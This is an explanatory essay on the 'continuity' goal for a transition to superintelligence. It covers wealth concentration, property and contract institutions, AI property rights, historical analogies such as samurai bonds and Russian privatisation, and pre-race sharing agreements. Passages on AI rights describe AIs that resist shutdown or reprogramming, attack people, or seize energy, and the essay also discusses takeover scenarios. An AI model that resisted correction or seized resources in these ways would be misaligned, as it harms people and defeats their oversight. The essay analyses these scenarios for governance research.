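# Continuity and Fair Allocation of Resources in a Transition to Superintelligence

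## What continuity means and why superintelligence puts it in question

Continuity is a proposed policy goal for a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field and could replace almost all human labour. A transition has continuity if institutions keep working, so that people can still make deals and rely on public support, and if wealth and power do not change hands more than necessary. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, who worked together on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed continuity as one of twelve goals that they think a strong plan for governing superintelligence would meet.

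### The assumption about machines and work

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what good policy would look like if cheap machines could do almost all human work, including scientific research and invention. The only exception would be work that customers specifically want a person to do, such as making goods by hand. Early machines might quickly build better ones, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion, and economic growth could plausibly speed up by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

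For scale, they note that world output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, or roughly 2% growth a year. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that after the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, in the form of emulated human brains, the economy could double every year or even every month. An economy that doubles every year grows at about fifty times the historical rate, and one that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year.

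Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as an assumption, without trying to prove it, and work out what would follow. They tell readers who reject the assumption to take the analysis as an intellectual exercise.

Superintelligence is still an assumption in October 2026. AI systems write working software and carry out parts of scientific research under human direction, but people do most of the world's paid work and no system can do nearly all of it.

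### Who receives the income

Income is what a person receives over a period, from wages, rent, interest, dividends or state benefits. Wealth is the value of what the person owns at a given moment, less debts. A young surgeon with student loans can have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired farmer may own valuable land and have little income. Economists divide national income into a labour share, which workers receive as pay, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as companies, machines and buildings.

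In a hypothetical economy, ten households produce 100 units a year and the labour share is 60%. All ten households work, and each earns 6 in wages. One of them also owns all the capital and collects the remaining 40, for a total of 46. If AI multiplies output by ten and cuts the labour share to 10%, each household earns 10 in wages and the owner collects another 900 from capital. Nobody is poorer, but the owner's share of total income has risen from 46% to 91%. If the labour share fell to 1% instead, each household would earn 1 in wages, and the nine without capital would be much poorer than at the start, in an economy ten times as rich. Real economies spread capital more widely, but the example shows why the division of income can matter as much as growth.

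A country's social contract includes how much inequality it tolerates and what it does for people who fall behind. Philosophers use the term for an agreement, usually hypothetical, that justifies the state's authority. In policy writing, it means the actual settlement on taxes, public goods, protection and tolerated inequality. Shafik (2018), in *A New Social Contract*, describes it in terms of the rights and obligations of citizenship, with people pooling resources to pay for agreed public goods and to support those hit by a shock.

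The social safety net is the part of this settlement that supports people who lose their income or cannot earn one, through programs such as unemployment benefit and disability payments. It can protect many households from falling incomes. Shafik cites a McKinsey Global Institute study of 25 advanced economies from 2005 to 2014, in which 65 to 70% of households had flat or falling incomes before taxes and transfers, but only 20 to 25% did afterward. In the United States, the safety net turned a 4% fall in market incomes into a 1% gain, with help from a stimulus plan that sent households more than $350 billion. But these losses were small compared with those in the scenario above, and most adults kept their jobs, so the study offers little evidence about what would happen if most wages disappeared.

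### A method for people who disagree about equality

Any proposal about who should gain from AI runs into old disputes over how much equality matters. Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid these disputes with what they call a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows the direction in which the arrival of superintelligence should shift the views of someone who starts from that position.

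The method begins with the weight *X* that a person thinks states should give to some objective today, say economic equality. It then identifies special circumstances *Y* that the transition to superintelligence would bring. The claim is that under *Y* the same person, reasoning from the same values, should give the objective a weight of *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*). The function *f* might add something to *X*. It might also change what the person means by equality, because some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others become more important.

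Suppose a socialist and a libertarian each rate, from 0 to 10, how much the state should worry about the distribution of wealth. The socialist says 8 and the libertarian says 1, to use illustrative numbers. Both then accept, for the sake of argument, that machines will do nearly all the work and that a single company or government might control the best of them. The socialist moves to 9, and now worries less about the gap between a banker's pay and a nurse's than about who owns the machines. The libertarian still doesn't mind people growing rich through trade, but objects to an owner so powerful that no court could hold it to a contract, and moves to 4. They still disagree and would probably favour different remedies. The socialist might want public ownership, and the libertarian might want widely held private shares. But both have reason to give the problem more attention than they do today.

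The shape of *f* determines whether new circumstances can create concern in someone who had none. They can if they add a fixed amount to everyone's concern, but not if they multiply existing concern. Bostrom and colleagues mention addition only as one possibility, and they concede that their approach depends on there being some pattern. If superintelligence had an unrelated implication for every ideology, *f* would be only a lookup table, and analysts would have to go back to defending one set of values or working through them one by one. They also rule out advice that defeats itself when everybody follows it. For example, a transition might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want a policy under which both attack more.

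The argument for continuity is openly conditional. Bostrom and colleagues say that a person should want continuity *to the extent* that he or she dislikes large shifts in wealth and power, whether because of a moral theory or only because he or she expects to lose from them. A revolutionary who wants the present order overturned could accept every factual premise without being persuaded. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's commentary posted online, summarizes the method as the view that facts matter separately from values. A reply to the commentary correctly adds that people also need to share a view of how the facts matter. Someone who thinks mostly about material consumption may draw few of the same conclusions from the facts as someone who thinks about dignity and relationships.

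### The wording of the goal

The first version of the text, by the same three people, was *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016). "Desiderata" here means desirable qualities of policies and institutions, and the abstract already describes them as considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. A substantial revision, version 4.3, followed in late 2018. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, it named the vector-field idea, explained it in full, and expanded the part on how governments should make decisions from one goal to three. Oxford University Press published the work in 2020 as a chapter of the collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

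In version 4.3 continuity stands under the heading of allocation, which covers the distribution of wealth, status and power. The goal asks for "a reasonable degree of continuity" and has two clauses:

- (i) The path should preserve order and keep institutions stable enough for people, companies and states to "benefit from opportunities for trade". These are opportunities "behind the current veil of ignorance", and the clause expressly includes "social safety nets".
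- (ii) The path should "prevent concentration and permutation from being unnecessarily large".

The veil of ignorance in clause (i) means that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or where or when. While that remains true, potential winners and losers can both gain from a bargain, much as homeowners gain from insuring against fire before they know whose house will burn. The bargain is of little use unless courts, governments and contracts survive long enough for someone to enforce it.

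In clause (ii), concentration means that the distribution of income or influence becomes more unequal. At the limit, one person, organisation or nation owns and controls everything. Permutation means that future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence. Either can happen without the other. If the rich and the poor swapped places overnight, permutation would be extreme but inequality would be unchanged. If the richest family's fortune grew until it dwarfed all the rest, and every other family kept its rank, wealth would become more concentrated without permutation.

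Clause (ii) depends most on the word "unnecessarily", which Bostrom and colleagues do not define. The word permits some change. A company that developed a safe and useful system could grow very rich without violating the clause, if there was no way to get that system with less inequality. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* paraphrases the goal as a wish for policies that better sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power, which is too strong. The clause rules out only avoidable shifts, and it includes no test for telling them from necessary ones. Such a test needs a baseline, and the current social contract is an obvious candidate, since it reflects how much inequality a society already accepts and on what terms.

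### Why the transition could break it

Bostrom and colleagues claim that extreme concentration and extreme permutation are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in familiar circumstances. They do not predict that either will occur, and they admit that they cannot fully justify even this weaker claim. They illustrate it with four mechanisms.

The simplest route is the one in the ten-household economy. Wage income has always been more evenly spread than income from capital, so if AI takes over human work and capital's share of income rises, income inequality rises too, other things equal. In some more drastic scenarios, the first superintelligent system gives whoever controls it a lead that nobody else can overcome, and they could then decide the future alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by the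 people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI.

Automated policing and surveillance could have a similar effect inside a country. A regime that can stay in power without the support of the public or wider elites is free to take a larger share of national output.

The remaining mechanism, churn, mainly produces permutation. Rapid and unpredictable change rewards people who happen to hold the right assets and wipes out the skills and businesses of others. Spreading one's investments is the standard defence, but Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why it may fail. Private companies and secretive start-ups are often closed to outside investors. By the time it is clear which assets are rising, much of the gain may be gone. Even someone with a perfectly diversified fortune can lose first place to someone who bet everything on one long shot and won. After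 the transition, ranks could instead become more fixed than they are now, because capital is easier to pass on to one's children than talent.

*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* suggests that the points about allocation would apply to any technological revolution, including the agricultural and industrial ones. That seems correct for churn. The argument from wages is different, because factory owners in the industrial revolution still needed many workers, who could bargain and strike. Machines that replace nearly all labour would remove that need.

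Another comment on the same page attacks clause (i) from the opposite side, arguing that law and money will hardly matter. The commenter says that developers who expect either utopia or extinction within five years will not fear prison, and that after superintelligence arrives, governments will matter only if someone has built it to care about them. This may be true if the transition takes days. But the longer it takes, the longer companies will still need electricity, staff and legal title to their data centres, which existing institutions can grant or withhold.

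### Goals that continuity is easily confused with

Non-turbulence, another goal on the list, is to avoid excessive losses from chaos and conflict during the transition. The worry is that change will come too fast, since international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to work out, and a government in a hurry may pass bad rules or see good ones go out of date. Non-turbulence overlaps with clause (i) of continuity, since both require order, but Bostrom and colleagues file it under efficiency, which concerns the total that people have to share. Universal benefit means that everyone exposed to the risk of the transition should receive some share of its gains. Epsilon-magnanimity means that a tiny fraction of vast resources should go to widely acceptable ends, such as a decent income for all.

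A transition could meet all three of these goals and still fail on continuity. Suppose one company came to own almost everything by lawful and orderly steps, then paid every person on Earth a comfortable income from a small fraction of its profits. There would be little turbulence, everyone would have a share, and the payments would satisfy epsilon-magnanimity. Clause (ii) would still count against the outcome if a feasible path would have kept ownership more widely spread.

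## Stable institutions: property, contracts and trade

A company that owns almost everything can pay everyone an income only if people accept its title to its assets and shops accept the money it pays out. Small fortunes and ordinary wages depend on the same two conditions. Clause (i) of continuity requires the institutions that support these conditions to last through the transition. They could fail to keep up with very fast change, and a party that had become far stronger than all the others might stop respecting them.

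### What trade needs

Most trade involves a promise that one side keeps later, so it needs more legal support than an immediate swap of apples for eggs. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, gives the example of a seller who gets 1 unit of value from some goods and a buyer who would get 6 from them and could pay 3. If both keep their word, each ends up with 3. But a buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller can cheat in the same way. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each is left with 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping their word. Their combined value rises from 2 to 6 because the goods go to the person who values them more.

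A buyer needs secure title, or someone with a better claim may take the goods. Fast technological change makes valuable things available before anyone has settled who owns them, such as inventions no person made or minerals that machines could not previously reach.

Money must keep a fairly predictable value, because most debts are fixed sums. If machines multiply output while the supply of money stays the same, prices fall and the real value of debts rises. If a government loses its revenue from wage taxes and prints money to pay its bills, prices rise and savings lose their value.

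Courts have to keep pace with rapid economic change. If a dispute takes two years to reach judgment in an economy that doubles every year, the sum at stake will fall to a quarter of its initial share of total output. Judges could use AI to work faster, but they would still need rules for situations that no legislature had considered.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that in turbulent conditions existing agreements might weaken and long-range planning become harder. They add that investors can hardly protect themselves against upheavals in which people violate contracts and property rights on a large scale. Even a diversified portfolio consists of claims on other people, so it has value only while they honour those claims.

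### A mortgage, a pension and a treaty

A $300,000 mortgage at a fixed 6% over 30 years costs about $1,800 a month. After five years the borrower still owes about $279,000. If the borrower then loses their job to AI and can't make the payments, the lender can seize the house. But in a town where thousands of people have lost their jobs at once, the house may sell for much less than the debt.

The lender can lose heavily even if the borrower never misses a payment. If investors can earn 50% a year elsewhere, the remaining 25 years of payments are worth only about $52,000 today, and the lender's claim has lost more than four-fifths of its value. The large shifts in wealth that clause (ii) is meant to limit can therefore happen even when everyone keeps their contracts and the courts work perfectly.

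A pension promise may have to last 65 years, from a worker's first contribution at 25 to a last payment at 90. If the pension rises with prices, it keeps its purchasing power but falls far behind other incomes when output multiplies. A pension linked to wages could do worse. In the harsher case of the ten-household economy described earlier, each wage fell from 6 to 1 while output rose tenfold, so a wage-linked pension would fall by five-sixths. Legislators could rewrite the formula, but the pensioner would then be relying on their goodwill rather than on the original promise.

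Treaties are more fragile, since no world court can force a powerful state to comply. Two equal powers might sign a ten-year treaty that caps the number of missiles on each side. If one economy then doubles every year and the other every two years, the faster-growing power's economy will be 32 times as large as its rival's when the treaty expires. That power may also have built weapons that the treaty does not cover. Rivals might do better to agree on terms before either pulls ahead, but the side that pulled ahead would still need some reason to keep them.

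### Whether a far stronger party would respect old claims

Robin Hanson has long argued that property could survive even if machines became vastly more capable than people and had quite different goals. He compares humanity to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares much more about whether the locals obey the law and respect other people's property than about whether they share the retiree's values.

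Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains why a majority might not seize a minority's property. A majority could take retirees' property today, but its members would first have to coordinate. One successful seizure would make the next easier, so everyone would have reason to fear becoming a later target. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are harder to attack, because they hear of the plan early and can retaliate or propose other victims. Hanson therefore wants machines to live, lend and trade under the same law as people while the machines gradually become powerful.

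Guive Assadi develops the argument in an essay, *The case for AI property rights*, and in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that fellow feeling is part of the answer, but he thinks the main reason is that a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He cites the Bolsheviks as evidence of the damage this would do. From 1918 to 1921 they nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food and eliminated private trade. Economic activity collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. Assadi argues that AIs owning property under the same rules as people would have the same reason to leave those rules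 alone, so property would protect people even if their labour had become worthless and they lived entirely on rents and dividends.

Assadi concedes that the argument fails if a single AI quickly surpasses all of civilisation, because it would have no other powerful agents to reassure. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement that could produce such an AI at only 5–10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed during so fast a burst and the AIs would have to generate all their own training data. This is a personal estimate, and he describes the underlying measurements as extremely noisy. The argument also fails if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property among themselves. Assadi doubts they will, since even perfectly rational parties struggle to make deals when they hide information or cannot commit to future actions.

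A rule that only AIs may own property is harder to dismiss, because a seizure frightens onlookers when they cannot tell who will be next, and this rule makes clear who is exempt. The Cherokees lost their land in the 1830s despite having treaties, farms and an 1832 Supreme Court judgment in their favour. Assadi calls their removal a serious mistake for the United States, since it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened later wars. But the settlers kept the land, and white Americans went on trusting their own deeds.

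Hanson could reply that the Cherokees lived apart under their own government, and that he too expects more violence between separate groups. Much therefore depends on how closely AIs and people share institutions before the AIs become dominant.

The argument has a larger gap. Fear of losing their own property next restrains only those who own something, and obedient machines would own nothing. If a single company or ruler commanded the machines, restraint would have to come from the fears of whoever was in charge, which might be slight once the regime no longer needed the public. Those in control wouldn't have to abolish property either, since heavy taxes or the issue of many new shares could make old claims nearly worthless while leaving them legally valid.

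*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues instead that trading with an AI is a poor substitute for having one that wants people to flourish. This seems right if anyone can build such a system and confirm that it has those values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson objects that proving this for the system and all its successors would require strict controls. He thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. Those contracts would still need an enforcer that the younger generation could not overpower.

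### What people could still sell

People without property need something to trade, and for most of them that is their labour. The usual case for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gains depend on how much of one thing each must give up to produce another.

Suppose that an AI running on one unit of hardware and a person can each design proteins or check racks of computer servers:

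| | Designs per hour | Racks per hour | Designs given up per rack checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is a hundred times better than the person at designing and five times better at checking racks. But in the time it takes to check one rack, the AI could produce two designs, while the person could produce only a tenth of one. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person one design for each rack checked. In an hour, the person checks ten racks and receives ten designs, instead of producing one alone. The AI gives up ten designs but saves enough hardware time to produce 20.

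That result says little about whether the person can live on the proceeds. An article on Econlib, an economics website, points out that comparative advantage tells us nothing about how the two sides divide the gains. The upper limit on the wage is easy to find, because no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If one hour of a person's work takes *h* hours of hardware time, and hardware rents for *c* dollars an hour, then the hourly wage *w* must satisfy

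*w* ≤ *c* × *h*.

In the example, the AI needs 12 minutes to check ten racks, so *h* is 0.2. If the hardware rents for $500 an hour, the person can earn up to $100 an hour. That maximum falls to $10 if the rent is $50, and to $1 if the rent is $5. At $1 an hour, a person who works eight hours a day earns $8, so they cannot survive if they need $24 a day for food and shelter, even if the AI is willing to trade.

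The economist Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein adopt, thinks human work could stay valuable because AIs would have such lucrative uses for scarce computing power. In the formula, *c* would stay high. This is plausible while chips are scarce, but high rents encourage companies to build more chips, which pushes the rent down towards the cost of making and powering another unit. Better software also reduces *h*, since the machine needs less time to do the worker's job. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a rebuttal of Smith, warns that economic models rest on simplifying assumptions that may not hold in a world full of AI. Here the doubtful assumption is that computing power remains scarce.

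Salib and Goldstein recognise a related danger. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, so trade could last if AIs were short of chips but break down if they were short of energy. AIs would then have an incentive to seize the world's energy and let people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. But such an AI might also end the chip shortage, on which people's wages depend.

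The ceiling does not apply where customers specifically want a person, because computing cannot replace what they are buying. Salib and Goldstein also note that when machines make most goods cheap, the sectors that still need people can take up a growing share of spending, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. We cannot infer from comparative advantage whether such work could employ most adults.

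### The comparison with ants

Grace (2023) responds to sceptics who often compare trade between superintelligence and people to trade between people and ants, which doesn't happen. She argues that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, chasing off pests and carrying glue into cracks, and that we could force them to do almost none of it. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar. She guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, in a country where light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would pay. AIs can talk to people, so this barrier would not prevent them from trading with us.

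Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas people may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. Her own figures also show that ants are attractive workers partly because they cost so little to feed. People, by contrast, need houses, heating and medicine, so a machine could easily undercut them even at a job they do well.

Her argument also covers services better than possessions. It is hard to force good work out of an ant, but quite easy to build on top of its nest. Similarly, an AI might want people's land and power stations without wanting the people. Assadi answers that parties of very unequal sophistication already respect each other's property. For example, Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But a state much stronger than Amazon protects that man, and it is unclear whether any such state would remain after a transition to superintelligence.

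### Contract and property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose protecting people by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, whereas most proposals begin with limits on AIs. These rights would apply to systems that are at least as capable as people and can pursue long-term goals. Salib and Goldstein model a world without these rights as a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other.

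| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and a company that finds its system pursuing unwanted goals will shut it down or reprogram it. A system with such goals therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to attack first. Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each receives 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would receive if neither attacked.

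Salib and Goldstein don't think that a right not to be switched off would reliably help. Such a right transfers value from people to AIs, so people would be tempted to withdraw it. A peace treaty between the two sides would fail as well, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain in which the other could sue. But a court could enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 of them each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. Each side then does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but a side that expects an attack still does best to strike first.

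The conclusion depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people place on later gains, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades required. With their numbers, this is true only if the discount is tiny. If either side sees more than a 0.06% chance that trade will collapse before the next bargain, the whole series is worth less than 5,000 and a surprise attack has a higher payoff. At one bargain a day, that is a risk of about 20% a year. Millions of simultaneous bargains would make peace more attractive, and Salib and Goldstein call their figures schematic. But in a fast transition, neither side could be confident that next year's terms would resemble this year's.

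The share people could bargain for also depends on each side's relative strength. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful share larger than that. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI would expect about 98%, and people could bargain for at most about 2%. Salib and Goldstein accept that a nearly omnipotent AI would have no reason to trade at all, though they believe an AI would have to be very powerful before this was true.

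There is also evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but everyone in those studies needed other people to make a living.

One objection is that the rights would make AIs rich and thus more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. They would also deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. The rights also pose a problem for continuity. If AIs earned most of the world's income and kept it, wealth would shift away from every present owner, peacefully and under valid contracts. This might satisfy clause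 (i) but badly fail clause (ii).

The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) also discusses practical difficulties, including how to tell one AI from another and whether companies could profitably build AIs with rights. If a system runs as a thousand copies, a court must decide whether they share one bank account. And a company has little reason to spend billions training a worker that can leave and keep its wages. Assadi sees an advantage in this, since companies would need AIs that wanted to repay their training costs and so would work harder on giving them the right goals. Companies might also simply lobby against the law.

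In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) makes a similar proposal on philosophical grounds. She argues that threatening an AI with modification or deletion teaches it to deceive, and that a mutually beneficial contract would be more stable. She acknowledges that alignment without control is far harder and needs very specific conditions. One condition must be that people still have something to offer the AI.

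### Samurai bonds and Russian privatisation

No society has dealt with superintelligence, but new regimes have often had to decide what to do about promises made under old ones. In 1868 a group of samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, overthrew the shogun and set up a national government under the emperor. Samurai families were about 5% of the population and had a hereditary claim to yearly stipends, which accounted for roughly a third of government spending. From 1873 the state conscripted commoners into a new army, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

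In 1876 Japan's Meiji government abolished samurai stipends and gave more than 300,000 holders government bonds with a total face value of about ¥174 million. Holders of the smallest stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years of payments at 7% interest, while holders of the largest received as little as five years of payments at 5%. The annual interest therefore replaced up to 98% of the smallest stipends but only about a quarter of the largest, although earlier cuts had already reduced most stipends.

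The government gained most, because it turned a permanent expense into a debt it could pay off. The great lords also did well, since even a quarter of an enormous income left them with capital, and some put their bonds into a new bank. A typical small holder received around ¥400 in bonds, which paid less than a labourer's wage. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, and many families sold their bonds. Some samurai revolted, and the conscript army defeated them in 1877.

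This is fairly good evidence that a stronger party may honour old claims at a discount instead of cancelling them. It is less comforting that the government honoured the samurai's claims because its new leaders were mostly samurai themselves, needed educated samurai to staff it, and had good cause to fear a revolt. Merchants who had lent money to the old feudal domains had less leverage, and the government cancelled their oldest loans and promised to repay many others over 50 years without interest.

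Russia's transition in the 1990s was faster and less orderly. The government freed most prices in January 1992, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year. People still owned their savings accounts, but the money in them bought almost nothing. Later in 1992 the government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. In most companies the existing managers and workers bought a majority of the shares, and the managers usually kept control. Tenants could take ownership of their flats at little or no cost, so millions of households kept something valuable.

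The largest gains went to a few bankers. In 1995 banks lent the government money against its stakes in oil and metals companies, often ran the auctions themselves, and generally ended up with the shares when the government did not repay. One bank acquired 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, for about $170 million. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds usually want to reduce inequality, not to have a few of the poor swap places with the rich, which is much of what happened in Russia.

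Later events give some support to Hanson's and Assadi's argument. By 1998 firms were settling about half of industrial sales by barter, partly because money and contracts had become so unreliable. The new fortunes were also insecure, because owners who had profited from weak law could not count on it to protect them. In 2003 the state arrested the head of the oil company Yukos, and the company's main production business soon passed to a state-owned rival. But fear of that outcome had not stopped the owners in 1995, which counts against the idea that parties with property will restrain themselves for the sake of the system.

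Russia's factory owners still needed workers, and Japan's government still needed soldiers, taxpayers and teachers. A samurai whose bonds no longer supported his family could look for work as a policeman or a clerk. If computing became so cheap that wages fell below the cost of food, a bondholder in the same position could not support a family by working instead.

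## Agreements made before the winner is known

Japan's new rulers honoured part of what they owed the samurai because they had some reason to fear them. Whoever controls superintelligence may have no one to fear, so people who want a share of the gains would do better to secure it by agreement early, while every contender could still lose. Bostrom and colleagues make this case using a considerably changed version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance.

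### Imagined and real ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or fortune. He used this hypothetical choice as a test of fairness, since people who don't know who they are cannot tilt the rules in their own favour, and he derived his principles of justice from it. The choosers also don't know their odds of being rich or poor, so he thought they would judge a society mainly by its worst position.

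The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar exercise in the 1950s, but his chooser assumes an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. A rational chooser would then pick the society with the highest average utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the person who gets it. Suppose that five people could each receive 20 units, or that one could receive 100 and the other four 15 each. Rawls's chooser takes the equal division, because the worst-off person gets 20 instead of 15. Harsanyi's chooser may prefer the unequal one, because the average is 32 units instead of 20.

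People really don't know who will build the first superintelligence, but they do know who they are, so their ignorance is much narrower than the kind Rawls imagined. Bostrom and colleagues call this an extension of Rawls's thought experiment, and they accept that some locations are less likely than others. The head of a leading AI company might put its chance of winning at 20%, while a farmer in Chad knows that hers is zero. Unlike the thought experiments of Rawls and Harsanyi, real uncertainty about the race doesn't force the company head to consider what life would be like as the farmer.

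### The insurance argument

The case for a bargain rests on four premises:

1. Several actors could win, and none of them knows who will.
2. The more wealth an actor has, the less it gains from an extra unit.
3. The winner can transfer part of its gains to the others.
4. The winner will keep an agreement to do so.

If all four hold, each actor does better by agreeing in advance to share, much as it would by buying insurance.

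Suppose five actors each own 1 unit and have an equal chance of winning a prize of 100. Their utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth, which rises by the same amount each time wealth doubles. If they agree to split the prize equally, each gets 20 and ends up with 21, for a utility of ln 21 = 3.04. If they don't, each has a 20% chance of ending up with 101 and an 80% chance of staying at 1. Since ln 1 is zero, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × ln 101 = 0.92, the same as receiving about 1.5 units for certain. The average payoff is 20 either way, but an actor with these preferences should be willing to give up more than nine-tenths of it to avoid the risk.

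The argument fails if utility is linear, meaning that the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. The gamble and the equal split are then both worth exactly 20, so even a small negotiating cost makes a deal worse than the gamble. Bostrom and colleagues think most actors have "fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth". That is surely true of most households, but it is less true of a company whose shareholders also own its rivals, since they have already spread their risk and simply want high expected profits. Someone with a cause that could absorb any amount of money might also prefer to gamble. Existing wealth matters too, because an actor that already owns 100 units values the same gamble at about 15, ten times as much as an actor that owns 1. The argument is therefore weakest for the rich companies and governments that are most likely to win.

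It also weakens as a favourite emerges. In the table below, one actor pulls ahead and the other four share the remaining odds equally.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least each rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 92 |
| 60% | 15 | 0.6 | 83 |
| 90% | 63 | 0.1 | 37 |
| 99% | 95 | 0.01 | 4.5 |

The leader rejects an equal split once its chance of winning passes 66%. Some deal remains possible until the leader is certain to win, but the leader can demand better terms as its chance rises. Overconfidence also leads parties to reject an equal split. If each of the five believes its own chance is 70%, all of them refuse, although at most one can be right.

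The farmer has no chance of winning, so contenders who only want insurance gain nothing by including her. She would have to rely on the separate goal of universal benefit, which Bostrom and colleagues base on fairness. Contenders might still include some bystanders out of self-interest, because they need something those bystanders have, such as chip factories, electricity or votes.

### Sharing power

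Bostrom and colleagues extend the insurance argument from wealth to power. They say most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, but the harm of losing control of your own life far outweighs the benefit of controlling nine others. They conclude that any scheme should guarantee individuals a minimum of power, perhaps as inalienable rights. They cite the main human rights treaties as evidence that governments already agree on something like this, but note that China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

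Typical people plausibly have this preference, but the people who run governments and AI companies may have an unusual appetite for power, and some of them might take the gamble.

Power is also harder than money to hand over later. A winner that keeps all the power can still pay out money every year for as long as it chooses, but it can cancel any elections it has promised, because nobody else has the means to stop it. If people are to have a share of power after the transition, they need to hold it beforehand, through courts, legislatures and armies that the winner does not control.

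### Why the winner might not keep its word

The fourth premise of the insurance argument is the hardest to satisfy. Before the race, all five actors gain from an agreement to split the prize. Afterwards, one of them holds 100 units and owes the others 80. Its utility is 3.04 if it hands them over and 4.62 if it refuses. The others can predict this, so they have little reason to give anything up in exchange for the promise. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

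A penalty can solve this problem if the winner thinks it is likely enough to be enforced. Suppose a winner who refuses to pay might lose the entire prize. It will then pay the 80 units only if it thinks the chance of losing the prize is above 34%. If it had promised only 10 units, a chance of just over 2% would be enough. Small promises are therefore far easier to enforce than equal shares, which counts in favour of epsilon-magnanimity. But a winner whose machines could defeat any court or army might think it has no chance of losing the prize.

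William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after artificial general intelligence (AGI) are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. They define AGI as AI that outperforms most skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. One reason not to wait is the veil of ignorance, since no party yet knows whether it will end up with the power. Another is the speed of events once the explosion begins. They imagine a century of technological change squeezed into ten years, a pace at which the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments that had failed to agree over years of calm would be unlikely to agree at that pace.

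The obvious parties to such an agreement are the United States and China. Suppose both think the United States has a 60% chance of winning and China a 40% chance. With the preferences used above, the United States should accept any guaranteed share over 15 units and China any share over about 5, so a 60–40 division is far better for both than a race. Real governments would find it harder to agree. Each already has a huge economy, which makes it more willing to gamble, and each may think it is ahead. Neither could easily check whether the other was running a secret project. And although they could divide money 60–40, a military lead for one puts the other at a disadvantage.

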